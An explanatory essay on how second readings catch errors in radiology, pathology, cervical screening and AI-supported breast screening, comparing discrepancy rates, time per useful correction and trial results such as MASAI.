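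The radiologists' average sensitivity also rose, from 77.5% to 90.8%, while false positives rose from 0.33 to 0.60 per scan. The gain in sensitivity may be somewhat exaggerated, because the reference standard included radiographers' marks that a radiologist had accepted. The 1.9 minutes saved also excludes the radiographer's time, an omission that would matter less if an AI made the marks.

In both studies, V is roughly 80% of D, so a draft could make the radiologist at most about 1.25 times as fast. That ratio is close to the running example's assumption for a full search (8 minutes out of 10) and about twice its assumption for an ordinary check (4 minutes out of 10). An AI draft might save more time than a trainee's if radiologists trusted it enough to search less, but they would then catch fewer omissions.

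Other measures of trainees' effect on speed are less useful here. Radiology Business' *Researchers track the costs, contributions of radiology residents* gives a median wait of 213 minutes for a finished report when a trainee was involved and 51 minutes otherwise, but the report spent most of this time waiting for someone. The researchers suggest that the senior radiologist could save time with a more focused review when a trainee's report is correct and complete. However, the senior radiologist has to review the report to find out whether it is correct and complete.

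Busy reviewers may be less thorough. Richard Sharpe and colleagues compared the preliminary and final versions of 15,659 neuroradiology reports and found that attendings who interpreted more cases made fewer edits (AuntMinnie, *can the editing process of residents preliminary reports be improved*). Many edits only change the wording, so this doesn't show that the busier attendings let more errors through.

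### RADPEER and the trouble with peer review

Hospitals also review reports after radiologists have signed them, mainly to monitor quality. The American College of Radiology introduced the best-known system, RADPEER, in 2002. A radiologist looks at a colleague's old report and the images and gives the report a score:

- 1: the reviewer agrees with the report.
- 2: there is a discrepancy, but it is an understandable miss.
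- 3: there is a discrepancy, and a radiologist should get this right most of the time.

The reviewer can add "a" to a score of 2 or 3 if the discrepancy probably doesn't matter to the patient, and "b" if it probably does. *Time Requirement and Feasibility of a Systematic Quality Peer Review of Reporting* (Maurer, Brönnimann and colleagues, 2020) reports that more than 18,000 American radiologists take part and have reviewed over 30 million reports.

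RADPEER reviewers rarely disagree with the original report. One analysis cited by Maurer and colleagues found disagreement, meaning a score of 2 or 3, in 2.91% of reviews. When eight neuroradiologists read 119 head CT scans without seeing each other's reports, they contradicted each other in 15.1% of cases and differed about the location or severity of findings in another 9.2%, according to a summary in the *American Journal of Neuroradiology*. Part of the gap must come from different definitions of disagreement. But RADPEER reviewers also see the original report before deciding, and they may hesitate to fault a colleague over something debatable.

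Hindsight can also change a score from 2 to 3, since a reviewer who has seen a later scan already knows where the tumor is. Brady reports that hindsight sways expert witnesses in malpractice cases too.

Maurer and colleagues measured how long such reviews would take. Three radiologists at Bern University Hospital each scored the same 150 reports. The average review took 60.4 seconds. A mammogram took 20 seconds, an ordinary X-ray 36 and an abdominal CT 90. By comparison, a full neuroradiology interpretation takes about 15 minutes, going by Diagnostic Imaging's *Study Assesses Contributing Factors to Diagnostic Errors in Neuroradiology*.

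This looks like strong evidence that checking is cheap. However, the team had chosen the image series and laid them out in advance, and the reviewers didn't have to write or correct a report. It is also unclear how much they caught:

| Reviewer | Experience | Average time | Reports scored 2 or 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 14 years | 34 seconds | 5 of 150 |
| 2 | 5 years | 74 seconds | 16 of 150 |
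| 3 | 5 years | 73 seconds | 19 of 150 |

The fastest reviewer objected to far fewer reports. This reviewer may have missed errors by hurrying, or the other two may have raised objections that a more experienced radiologist would have dismissed.

The patients' later records give some support to the second explanation. The reviewers gave four examinations a score of 3, the worst. In one, a biopsy confirmed the small bladder cancer that a reviewer had suspected in a patient already known to have such cancers. In another, a patient with diverticulitis, an inflammation of the bowel, recovered completely. The other two showed suspicious signs around the pancreas or liver that had been stable for years, and doctors found no clear cause. Among the reports scored 2, follow-up did not confirm a possible lung infection or another possible case of diverticulitis. If Bern had counted every discrepancy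 as the first radiologist's error, it would have blamed some radiologists for not reporting problems that weren't there.

### Readings per useful correction

The studies above allow rough estimates of how many reports someone has to re-read to make one correction that matters, and emergency X-rays provide another. In Tranovich, Gooch and Dougherty (2019), *Radiograph Interpretation Discrepancies in a Community Hospital Emergency Department*, emergency doctors interpreted 16,111 X-rays outside normal hours, and radiologists read them the next morning. There were 1,044 discrepancies, three-quarters of which needed no action. Most of the rest needed only a phone call, for instance to order an antibiotic, and 20 led to a return visit.

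| Second reading | What counts as useful | Number | Readings per useful correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trainees' overnight CT and MRI | Could have changed immediate care | 56 of 993 | 18 |
| Trainees' overnight CT and MRI | Major discrepancy | 18 of 993 | 55 |
| CT of abdominal and pelvic injuries | Changed the patient's care | 2.3% of 512 | 43 |
| Emergency head CT | Clinically significant error | 4 of 1,081 | 270 |
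| Emergency doctors' X-ray readings | Phone call or return visit | About 250 of 16,111 | 64 |
| Emergency doctors' X-ray readings | Return visit | 20 of 16,111 | About 800 |

These figures are based on the assumption that the second reader was always right. If consultants are right as often as the specialists were in the neuroradiology and pediatric studies, the 18 in the first row rises to 20 or 21.

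The time spent per correction also depends on how long each reading takes. If reviewing an overnight scan takes 9 minutes, as the brain MRI timings suggest, a consultant spends about 160 minutes for each correction that could have changed immediate care. That seems worthwhile when the missed finding might be a bleed in the brain. A radiologist reviewing emergency doctors' X-ray readings at 36 seconds each, the average in Bern, spends about 40 minutes for each phone call or return visit that results, or about 8 hours if only return visits are counted.

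Geijer and Geijer suggest double reading only high-risk types of examination. In the Nottingham data, serious discrepancies were most common in scans of the chest, abdomen and pelvis, where 23 of 278 had one. A consultant who reviewed only those scans would find a serious discrepancy in every 12 readings, on average, instead of every 18 when reviewing all scans, but would miss 33 of the 56 serious discrepancies.

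## Second reviews of tissue and cervical slides

Discrepancy rates in pathology vary as widely as those in radiology. The College of American Pathologists' *Interpretive Diagnostic Error Reduction in Surgical Pathology and Cytology* (2015), a presentation of the evidence behind a guideline on reviewing cases, gives a median discrepancy rate of 18.3% across 116 studies. The rate was below 7.5% in a quarter of the studies and above 34.5% in another quarter. The median rate of major discrepancies was 5.9% across the 78 studies that counted them.

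Some of the variation comes from definitions. Evans and Snead (2024) note in *Understanding the errors made by artificial intelligence algorithms in histopathology* that the same research contains 81 different definitions of a major or significant discrepancy. Some studies count any disagreement that could have changed the patient's treatment, and others count only those that did.

The rate a study reports can depend heavily on whether it counts major discrepancies or changes in treatment. *Interpretive Diagnostic Error Reduction* (Dintzis, Raab and colleagues, 2026), the evidence tables for an update of the guideline, lists a study of 502 breast biopsies from patients referred to a specialist hospital. Reviewers there found major discrepancies in 8% of cases, but only 3% of patients had a documented change in management. The 3% is a minimum because the hospital lost track of most of the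 other patients with major discrepancies. In another listed study, pathologists reviewed 237 samples of fluid from washing the pelvis and found nine major discrepancies, only two of which would have changed treatment.

### Why specialist centers find more

The College's figures also depend heavily on where the cases come from:

| Type of study | Median discrepancy rate | Median major discrepancy rate |
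| --- | --- | --- |
| Review within one institution | 10.9% | 1.2% |
| Review of another institution's cases | 23.0% | 7.4% |
| Many organs | 9.1% | 3.9% |
| One organ or organ system | 25.2% | 8.0% |

Major discrepancies are about six times as common when the case comes from another institution. As with scans referred to specialist hospitals, the mix of cases probably explains much of this. Patients go to a cancer center because someone has found or suspects cancer, often of a rare type. Reviewers may also be more willing to contradict a stranger than a colleague.

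Difficult categories can raise the discrepancy rate even when the readers are the same. Dintzis and colleagues include a study in which American pathologists read breast biopsies that an expert panel had already diagnosed. The pathologists recognized 96% of invasive cancers but agreed with the panel on only 48% of cases of atypia, in which cells look abnormal but are not cancer. A hospital that sends mostly atypia for review will therefore find a high discrepancy rate even if its pathologists are good.

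The quality of the first laboratory matters too. In *Impact of review of histopathology specimens at a tertiary oncology hospital* (2022), Dey, Lali and colleagues reviewed 700 cases that other hospitals had sent to a cancer center in Kolkata, India. They found major discrepancies in 117 cases (17%), and a third pathologist confirmed each one. In 44 of these, one diagnosis was cancer and the other was benign. Two American centers had major discrepancy rates of 6.3% and 2.2%. Dey and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the referring hospitals' lack of access to immunohistochemistry, which uses antibodies to stain particular proteins and helps tell one tumor from another.

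A reviewer who orders new stains does more than check the first pathologist's reading. In Minig, Bosch and colleagues (2019), *Relevance of minor discrepancies at second pathology review in gynaecological cancer*, specialists in Valencia, Spain, needed new immunohistochemical stains for 182 of the 259 patients whose cases they reviewed. Such a review could easily take more work than the original diagnosis. The specialists found major discrepancies in 6.9% of cases and minor ones in 26.6%. In at least 25 of the 69 minor discrepancies, the first report had left out the tumor's grade, so the two pathologists had not disagreed about it.

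The Valencia team usually received only some of the slides or tissue blocks. Minig and colleagues cite a study in which reviewers disagreed with the original diagnosis in 12% of the 468 cases with selected slides and 18% of the 128 cases with complete sets. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but reviewers can't find a tumor on a slide they don't receive. The slides the first pathologist picked to support the diagnosis are also less likely to show anything he or she overlooked.

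As in radiology, a specialist's disagreement doesn't prove that the first reader was wrong, but one study in Dintzis and colleagues' tables has unusually good evidence about who was right. The first pathologist had found that melanoma, a skin cancer, had spread to the lymph nodes of 322 patients. Experts re-examined the nodes and decided that 38 of the patients had no spread. Five years later, 86.7% of those 38 were alive without a recurrence, compared with 85.9% of patients whose nodes had been negative from the start and 53.2% of those whose positive result the experts had confirmed. The experts seem to have been right about most of the 38, some of whom would otherwise have qualified for cancer drugs they didn't need.

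### What routine records miss

A laboratory that relies on its own records can find a much lower rate. Salem, Abdulvahab and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Diagnostic Discrepancies in the Pathology Departments*, reviewed two years of discrepancy meetings at the Wigan and Salford hospitals in England. The departments had handled 38,824 specimens, and the meetings confirmed 26 cases with discrepancies, or about 0.07%. None had harmed a patient. Salem and colleagues conclude that the error rate is acceptable.

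The low rate more likely reflects how few errors reached the meetings. The College of American Pathologists warns that a review process that finds errors in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases may not be sensitive enough, and the Wigan and Salford rate is below that. Nobody systematically re-read the slides. Twelve of the 26 were found because a pathologist looked at the slides again before or during a meeting about the patient's treatment. Such meetings are time-consuming. Salem and colleagues cite an Irish hospital where pathologists spent an average of 2.4 hours preparing for each one.

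Rereading the same slides would not have caught some errors, no matter how many pathologists did so independently. In several breast biopsies at Wigan and Salford, the laboratory had cut three thin slices from the tissue, and a pathologist had correctly found nothing wrong with them. Additional slices, requested later, showed cancer or atypia.

### Errors found and errors that change care

An error in reading a prostate biopsy doesn't always affect the patient's care. Evans and Snead describe a study that looked for lesions that pathologists had missed in the biopsies of 3,251 patients. It found 87 errors, but correcting them would definitely have changed the patient's care in only 15 cases and might have in another 17. In a biopsy, a doctor takes several thin cylinders of tissue, called cores, from different parts of the prostate. If cancer in one core has already led to a diagnosis, finding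 more in another may show that the disease is on both sides, but that doesn't always change the treatment.

How good the review looks therefore depends on which errors are counted. Reviewers found one error for about every 37 patients, one that might have changed care for about every 100, and one that definitely would have for every 217. In the formulas for the cost of a check, the loss L from an error is an average, and most of these errors would add little or nothing to it.

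In another study that Evans and Snead cite, reviewers of 4,192 prostate biopsies changed the diagnostic category in 146. They upgraded 32 to cancer, including 22 that the first pathologist had called benign. Calling a cancer benign can delay treatment, but the delay may do little harm if the prostate cancer is small and slow-growing. Evans and Snead want researchers to report these details for AI errors too, because sensitivity and specificity don't show how serious a missed cancer is.

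Double reading seems to have prevented false alarms better than missed cancers in a specialist prostate service. *Errors in prostate core biopsy diagnosis in an era of specialisation* covers 2,600 biopsies that eight specialists reported over three years. A second pathologist read every new cancer diagnosis, and all the biopsies were later reviewed for treatment meetings. The false-positive rate was 0.06%, down from 0.4% a decade earlier, while the false-negative rate rose from 1.5% to 1.8%.

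One would expect this from double reading only the cancers. Specialization may also have contributed to the fall in false positives.

### Random and targeted review of tissue

Stephen Raab and colleagues compared reviewing a random sample of cases with reviewing selected types of case, and the College's presentation gives their results:

| Review | Cases reviewed | Errors found | Major errors found | Readings per major error |
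| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random 5% of cases | 7,444 | 195 (2.6%) | 27 (0.36%) | 276 |
| Focused on selected types of case | 380 | 50 (13.2%) | 12 (3.2%) | 32 |

The focused review found almost nine times as many major errors per reading, but neither approach comes close to catching them all. If major errors were as common in the 95% of cases that the random review skipped as in the 5% it covered, it missed more than 500.

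Andrew Renshaw and Edwin Gould studied their hospital's amended reports to find the best cases to review a second time. Reviewing every case with a nondiagnostic, atypical or suspicious result would have meant re-reading 4% of cases and covered 14% of the amended reports. Reviewing all breast, gynecologic and endocrine cases, plus all cell samples from outside the cervix, would have meant re-reading 26.9% of cases and covered 88% of the amended reports.

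The second plan is impressive because it finds most of the errors with about a quarter of the work. However, Renshaw and Gould seem to have chosen the categories from the same records they used to measure the yield, so another hospital should expect a lower yield. Amended reports also include only errors that somebody noticed, so the department's skin diagnoses will look safe to skip if nobody ever questions them.

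The first plan shows that a pathologist's own doubts are of limited use in choosing cases to review. Uncertain diagnoses were 3.5 times as likely as the average case to need amending, but pathologists had not marked the diagnosis as uncertain in 86% of the amended reports.

The timing of a review matters as much as the choice of cases. The College of American Pathologists' *Interpretive Diagnostic Error Reduction* (2026) counts a review as timely if the pathologist finishes it, and corrects any mistake, before treatment begins. In Valencia, eight of the 18 patients with major discrepancies had already completed treatment when they asked for a second opinion. After one hospital began reviewing cases before reports went out, the share of reports needing amendment fell from 1.3% to 0.6%. Some of that fall is automatic, because a correction made before a report goes out doesn't count as an amendment,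 but it still keeps the wrong diagnosis from reaching the patient's doctor.

According to *Histopathologic Review of Previously Negative Prostatic Core Needle Biopsies*, having two pathologists read every case before the report goes out would be best for accuracy, but few hospitals would do so because of the cost and delay.

### Cervical screening and the 10% rule

In American laboratories, the person who screens a cervical slide is usually a cytotechnologist rather than a doctor. The screener searches tens of thousands of cells for the few that might be precancerous, and abnormal slides go to a pathologist. Nobody would normally look at a negative slide again, so federal rules require a supervisor or experienced cytotechnologist to rescreen at least 10% of negative cases. These must include some chosen at random and some from patients at higher than average risk.

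Federal rules also bar anyone from screening more than 100 slides in 24 hours. This is a maximum, not a target, and each laboratory must set a personal limit for every screener and reconsider it at least every six months. Rescreened slides count toward the reviewer's own limit, so checking reduces how many new slides a reviewer can screen. *Pathology Proposed Revisions* (2026), from Wadsworth Center, New York's public health laboratory, would allow no more than 80 gynecologic slides a day, over at least eight hours. Over eight hours, 80 slides allow 6 minutes each, compared with 4.8 minutes for 100 slides.

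Rescreening 10% of negative slides can't catch many missed cases. Suppose screeners call 10,000 slides negative and are wrong about 50 of them. A random tenth will contain about five of the 50. If the second screener detects 80% of abnormal slides, they will find about four, or 8% of the 50. Even a perfect second screener would find only about 10%. Including high-risk patients can raise this somewhat, but most missed cases will still be among the slides that nobody rescreens.

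The rule may do more good by identifying poor screeners, although chance makes this difficult too. Suppose a screener calls 6,000 slides negative in six months and misses an abnormality on 0.5% of them. The 10% check will find an average of 2.4 of these errors. For a colleague who misses twice as many, it will find an average of 4.8, but about one time in seven it will find two or fewer, and the laboratory could easily mistake the worse screener for an average one.

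The alternatives are to rescreen every slide fully, look at every slide quickly, or choose slides that are more likely to be wrong. British laboratories long used the quick method, known as rapid review. The next table compares the three methods for the same 10,000 slides and 50 missed cases, assuming that a full reading takes 5 minutes and detects 80% of the abnormal slides, and that a rapid review takes half a minute and detects 40%. These detection rates are invented. The targeted method chooses a tenth of the slides, which contain a third of the missed cases, roughly the concentration that Renshaw and Gould found in tissue.

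| Check of negative slides | Time | Missed cases caught | Time per case caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random 10%, full reading | 83 hours | 4 | 21 hours |
| All slides, full reading | 833 hours | 40 | 21 hours |
| Targeted 10%, full reading | 83 hours | 13 | 6 hours |
| All slides, rapid review | 83 hours | 20 | 4 hours |

Random sampling finds no more missed cases per hour than rescreening every slide, and takes less time only because it covers a tenth of the slides. Rapid review takes as long as the 10% sample and finds more missed cases if it detects more than 8% of them. To find more than the targeted review, it has to detect more than about 27%. These comparisons ignore false alarms, which a hurried look could increase, and the difficulty of staying alert when only one slide in 200 is abnormal.

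### MAVARIC: when a machine chooses where to look

An automated microscope can also shorten the search. It scans the slide and shows the screener a limited number of areas, called fields of view. The screener searches the whole slide only if something in those fields looks suspicious. American regulators therefore raised the daily slide limit for screeners who use these devices. CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* reports a limit of 200 slides with the first such device, in 2003, and 170 with a rival device in 2008.

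The British trial *MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011) tested whether machine-assisted reading works as well as a person searching the slide. The researchers recruited women aged 25 to 64 who were having routine screening in Manchester. They randomly assigned a third to have their slides read only manually and the rest to have theirs read both manually and with machine assistance, so that they could compare the two methods on the same slides.

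Machine assistance made screeners 60–80% more productive, so each slide took roughly 40% less time. But machine-assisted reading detected about 8% fewer cases of serious disease (moderate or severe precancerous changes, or cancer) than manual reading. A woman usually had a biopsy only if at least one reading was abnormal, so the trial could compare the two methods but could not count the disease that both missed.

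According to Medical News Today, most of the shortfall came from low-grade abnormalities that manual screeners noticed but machine-assisted screeners missed. Screeners also found the machine-assisted work monotonous and preferred to search the slides themselves.

Despite the productivity gain, the two methods were similarly cost-effective, presumably because the machines cost money and reading the slide is only part of the cost of screening. Kitchener and colleagues concluded that introducing the technology was not justified because it was less sensitive and its savings were uncertain.

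They were more positive about another of the machine's functions, which was to mark some slides as needing no further review (20–25% of them, according to the trial's entry in the ISRCTN registry). If laboratories had relied on this only for routine screening samples, they would have missed less than 1% of the serious disease. So most of the machine-assisted method's loss probably came from slides that a person examined only in part. As with the selected slides in Valencia, a careful checker could still miss disease because someone or something else had chosen what to show.

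### AI as a second reader of tissue slides

An AI can instead check the pathologist's work. After the pathologist calls a biopsy benign, the AI examines the same slides and flags any spots that look like cancer. The pathologist then only has to judge those spots, without another long search through the slides.

Evidence that using AI this way reduces errors is still limited. Dintzis and colleagues asked whether AI changes the error rate and searched for studies published up to October 2024. *CAP Publishes New Guidance on Measuring, Managing A.P. Errors* (2026), a commentary on the resulting guideline, says they found a small body of AI research, including signs that some tools help pathologists agree with each other. The guideline strongly recommends that pathologists review cases and do so promptly, but none of its recommendations or good practice statements concerns AI.

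Most studies also haven't measured how useful AI would be as a second reader. Evans and Snead searched the literature and found mainly small studies of how accurately a single AI tool performed one narrow task. As with a human second reader, accuracy alone doesn't show how many of the first reader's errors the tool would catch. Nor does it show whether the pathologist would believe an alert.

Two of the studies that Evans and Snead describe are more informative. In one, researchers re-examined colon biopsies that had normal reference labels but that an AI had confidently classified as abnormal. Several turned out to be abnormal, so the AI had in effect caught labeling errors. In the other, the AI tool Paige Prostate missed cancer in five cores. Four of those patients had cancer in another core that the AI did detect, and the fifth was already under surveillance for a small cancer, so the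 misses probably would have made little difference to treatment.

The number of alerts per error caught depends mostly on how many errors the pathologist has left to find. Suppose an AI checks 1,000 biopsies that pathologists have called benign, catches 90% of the missed cancers and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Suppose also that a pathologist needs 3 minutes either to deal with an alert or to re-read a whole biopsy, and that a human re-reading catches 80% of the missed cancers. All of these numbers are invented, except that a miss rate of 2% is close to the 1.8% in the specialist prostate service:

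| | 2% of benign results wrong | 0.2% of benign results wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed cancers caught by the AI | 18 of 20 | 1.8 of 2 |
| Alerts | 67 | 52 |
| Alerts per cancer caught | 3.7 | 29 |
| Pathologist's time per cancer caught, with AI | 11 minutes | 86 minutes |
| Pathologist's time per cancer caught, re-reading everything | 3 hours | 31 hours |

The AI saves a lot of time in both columns if the pathologist recognizes the cancer once the AI has pointed to it. This assumption is much harder to make in the second column, where 28 of every 29 alerts are false. If the pathologist dismissed half of the correct alerts, the time per cancer caught would double and the AI's effective detection rate would fall from 90% to 45%, well below the rate for human re-reading.

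## Breast screening: replacing one of two readers with AI

Breast screening in Europe already uses two readers, so programs can use AI to save time and still have a person look at every scan. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) describes the Norwegian arrangement. Two radiologists independently score each breast from 1 (no sign of cancer) to 5 (high suspicion). If either gives a score of 2 or more, radiologists discuss the case at a consensus meeting and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. In 2024, 7.2% of examinations went to a consensus meeting, and the program recalled 3.2% of women and detected cancer in 0.63%.

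Other programs settle disagreements differently. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, studied two London centers. One sends a case to arbitration only if the two readers disagree about a recall, and the other arbitrates every proposed recall. They had pairs of readers arbitrate old cases from both centers. If one reader's decision to recall had been enough, 8.7% of the women without cancer would have faced more tests. Arbitration cut this to 3.5%, but the arbitrators also dismissed 7.4% of the cancers that screening had originally found.

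A second reader finds few additional cancers. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or about one extra cancer for every 2,300 second readings. At the Norwegian average of 41 seconds per reading, finding each extra cancer takes about 26 hours of reading, plus the time spent in consensus meetings.

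### Computer-aided detection in the 2000s

Clinics have tried using software as a cheap second reader before. In the 2000s, many American clinics used computer-aided detection (CAD), which marked suspicious spots on a mammogram for the radiologist to consider. They hoped it would point out cancers that a radiologist reading alone would miss.

In a study cited by Lång and colleagues, Fenton and colleagues found that detection of in situ cancers rose by 34% after clinics introduced CAD, from 1.17 to 1.57 per 1,000 mammograms. (In situ cancers have not spread into the surrounding tissue, and some never will.) The increase was not statistically significant, and detection of invasive cancers did not rise. CAD also produced more false alarms and higher costs, and Lång and colleagues conclude that its use in screening could not be justified.

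Newer AI is more accurate than CAD, which only gave the radiologist more spots to check. Newer systems also score the whole examination, and a screening program can use that score to decide how many people should read it. Transpara, the system Lång and colleagues used, was trained partly on earlier mammograms in which radiologists had missed a visible cancer. It should therefore be less likely to miss the same kinds of cancer that radiologists miss than an AI trained only on their reports.

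### The MASAI trial

The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to the usual two radiologists without AI. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe what happened to the scans in the AI group:

1. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of examinations would get each score.
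2. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1–9. Two radiologists read those scored 10, which were 7.2% of the total.
3. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were supposed to turn the marks on only after reading the case without them.
4. The AI labeled about 1% of examinations "extra high risk". Radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.
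5. Radiologists could refer difficult cases to a consensus meeting, as they could in the control group.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings, including consensus meetings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |

The AI group needed 44% fewer readings per woman, and screening found 29% more cancers. The number of false alarms was almost the same.

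In MASAI, a radiologist still read every scan, and was supposed to do so before seeing the AI's marks. For about 92% of the women, the AI replaced the second reader who would have checked that radiologist's work. Like the targeted reviews in pathology, the trial kept second readings for the cases most likely to need them. Its results are impressive, but it did not test whether a radiologist can check an AI's work with less effort than reading the scan.

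The AI was good at identifying those cases. Lång and colleagues break down the results for the first 40,000 or so women in the AI group:

| AI score | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

If the single reader of the scans scored 1–7 had missed as many cancers as they found, even a perfect second reader would have needed about 5,000 readings to find each missed cancer. That is over twice the average for ordinary double reading.

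It is less clear why screening found more cancers. The marks may have drawn attention to spots that radiologists had overlooked. The scores may also have changed how readily radiologists recalled women. Lång and colleagues hoped this change would lead to fewer false alarms on low-scoring scans and fewer missed cancers on high-scoring ones. The trial tested the scores, the marks and the recall instruction together, so it cannot separate their effects.

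Radiologists did not simply obey the AI, since they recalled only 39% of the women labeled extra high risk, despite the instruction. Lång and colleagues take the steady false alarm rate as a sign that AI did not introduce harmful automation bias, the tendency to give an automated suggestion more weight than it deserves. But that rate is little evidence of whether a low score made radiologists careless, and experiments with deliberately false suggestions are a more direct test.

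In this part of Sweden, the second radiologist can see the first one's decision, so the trial compared AI with a less independent form of double reading than some programs use. It also relied on one reading unit, one AI system, one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists.

### Did AI reduce the number of missed cancers?

Finding more cancers at screening does not always help patients, because some would never have caused harm. MASAI's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that are diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening.

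In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.41).

The trial aimed to show that screening with AI was non-inferior, meaning not worse than screening without it by more than a margin chosen in advance, in this case 20%. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). AI narrowly met this criterion, because the top of that range is just below 1.20. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "Fewer missed cancer cases". This is true of the raw counts, 82 with AI and 93 without, but the trial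 does not establish that AI caused the difference.

Sensitivity, the share of screen-detected and interval cancers that screening found, was significantly higher with AI (80.5%, 338 of 420) than without it (73.8%, 262 of 355). Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Screening detected 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. If AI had mainly caught cancers that were about to cause symptoms, these two differences should have been closer.

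Some of the gap may be chance. The rest is presumably cancers that would have stayed hidden for at least two years. Finding them early could save lives if they would have become dangerous, but otherwise it exposes women to treatment they don't need.

The evidence is mixed on whether the extra cancers were mostly dangerous ones. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of these were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. AI-supported screening did not find more low-grade in situ cancers, the kind most likely to be harmless. It also found 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with 6 without AI. However, the biggest increase by grade was in the least aggressive invasive cancers, from 67 to 100. The next screening round should help settle the question. If AI mostly found dangerous cancers earlier, the AI group should have fewer of them next time, particularly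 advanced ones.

### How much time does this save?

MASAI counted readings but did not time them. Lång and colleagues assume 50 readings an hour, which would mean AI saved 4.6 months of one radiologist's work in screening the first 80,000 women.

Other studies disagree about whether AI changes the time per reading:

- In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, the average time fell from 21 seconds to 13 with AI. But sensitivity also fell by 7%, so the radiologists may have been faster partly because they searched less. The sample contained far more cancers than ordinary screening does.
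- An earlier study cited there found the opposite, an increase from 63 seconds to 72.
- *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a study in which the time barely changed (146 seconds and 149).
- *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* could not measure reading times without AI. With AI, German radiologists averaged 39 seconds on scans that the AI had tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the rest.

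MASAI's 44% probably overstates the time saved only slightly, even though the trial mostly removed second readings of easy scans. If Swedish radiologists took 39 seconds over scans scored 1–7 and 67 seconds over the others, and two of them spent 2.2 minutes on each consensus case, as in Norway, the trial would have saved about 40% of the time. This estimate assumes that radiologists do not slow down when they know that nobody else will read the scan.

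Even a large cut in reading time frees up little of a breast radiologist's week. Hovda and colleagues estimate that reading screening mammograms takes up 9% of radiologists' work at Norwegian breast centers, so replacing one of the two readers with AI for every woman would save half of that, or 4.5%.

False alarms can easily cancel this time saving. Hovda and colleagues allow one minute for a reading and an hour for assessing a recalled woman, so one extra recall uses up the time saved on 60 readings. By these figures, the saving would disappear if Norway's recall rate rose from 3.2% to about 4.9%. MASAI was far from that point. It avoided about 48,000 readings, or about 800 hours of work, and added 83 recalls, or about 83 hours.

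### When arbitrators check the AI

A program can also fully replace the second reader with AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, describes the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, in which one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists. The recall rate was 4% lower, according to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*.

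In this arrangement, arbitrators settle disagreements between the radiologist and the AI. In London, Warren and colleagues compared two human readers with one human reader plus Google's AI, using the records of 45,602 women. Using AI halved the number of human readings, but arbitrations rose by 142% at the center that arbitrates only disagreements and by 22% at the other. Assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading, they estimate total reading time fell by 40%.

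The arbitrators were checking the AI's work, and they threw away most of its advantage. Because the researchers had 39 months of follow-up, they could count cancers that the original screening had missed:

| Cancers flagged for recall | Two human readers | One human reader plus AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Later interval cancers, before arbitration | 15.4% | 32.4% |
| Later interval cancers, after arbitration | 5.9% | 8.8% |
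| Cancers found at the next screening, before arbitration | 12.8% | 34.0% |
| Cancers found at the next screening, after arbitration | 5.5% | 8.1% |

Arbitrators overruled the AI in 93 cases that it had correctly flagged for recall, including 80 cancers that the original screening had missed. Some of these decisions were reasonable, because the AI had failed to mark the right place in 36 of the 84 cases where experts had marked the cancer's true location. But in 24 cases the AI had marked only the cancer, and the arbitrators still overruled it.

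The arbitrators also saw far more false alarms than cancers. In the group with AI, they spared about 33 healthy women a recall for every cancer they dismissed. A missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary recall, but someone who sees that many false alarms will find it hard to believe the occasional faint sign of a real cancer. The arbitrators also knew that their decisions would not affect any patient, so they may have behaved differently than they would in a real clinic.

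### Letting AI clear some scans alone

If only one low-scoring scan in 5,000 leads to a cancer diagnosis, radiologists may not need to read those scans. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) tested this on 31,301 women in Spain, using the same version of Transpara as MASAI. Every woman's scan went through both ordinary double reading and an AI strategy. In the AI strategy, scans scored 1–7 counted as normal without human review, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

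The AI strategy cut human readings by 64% and found 15% more cancers. But its recall rate was 15% higher, and it failed the non-inferiority test for recalls. If a recall takes an hour and a reading takes a minute, the extra recalls would use up about a third of the time saved.

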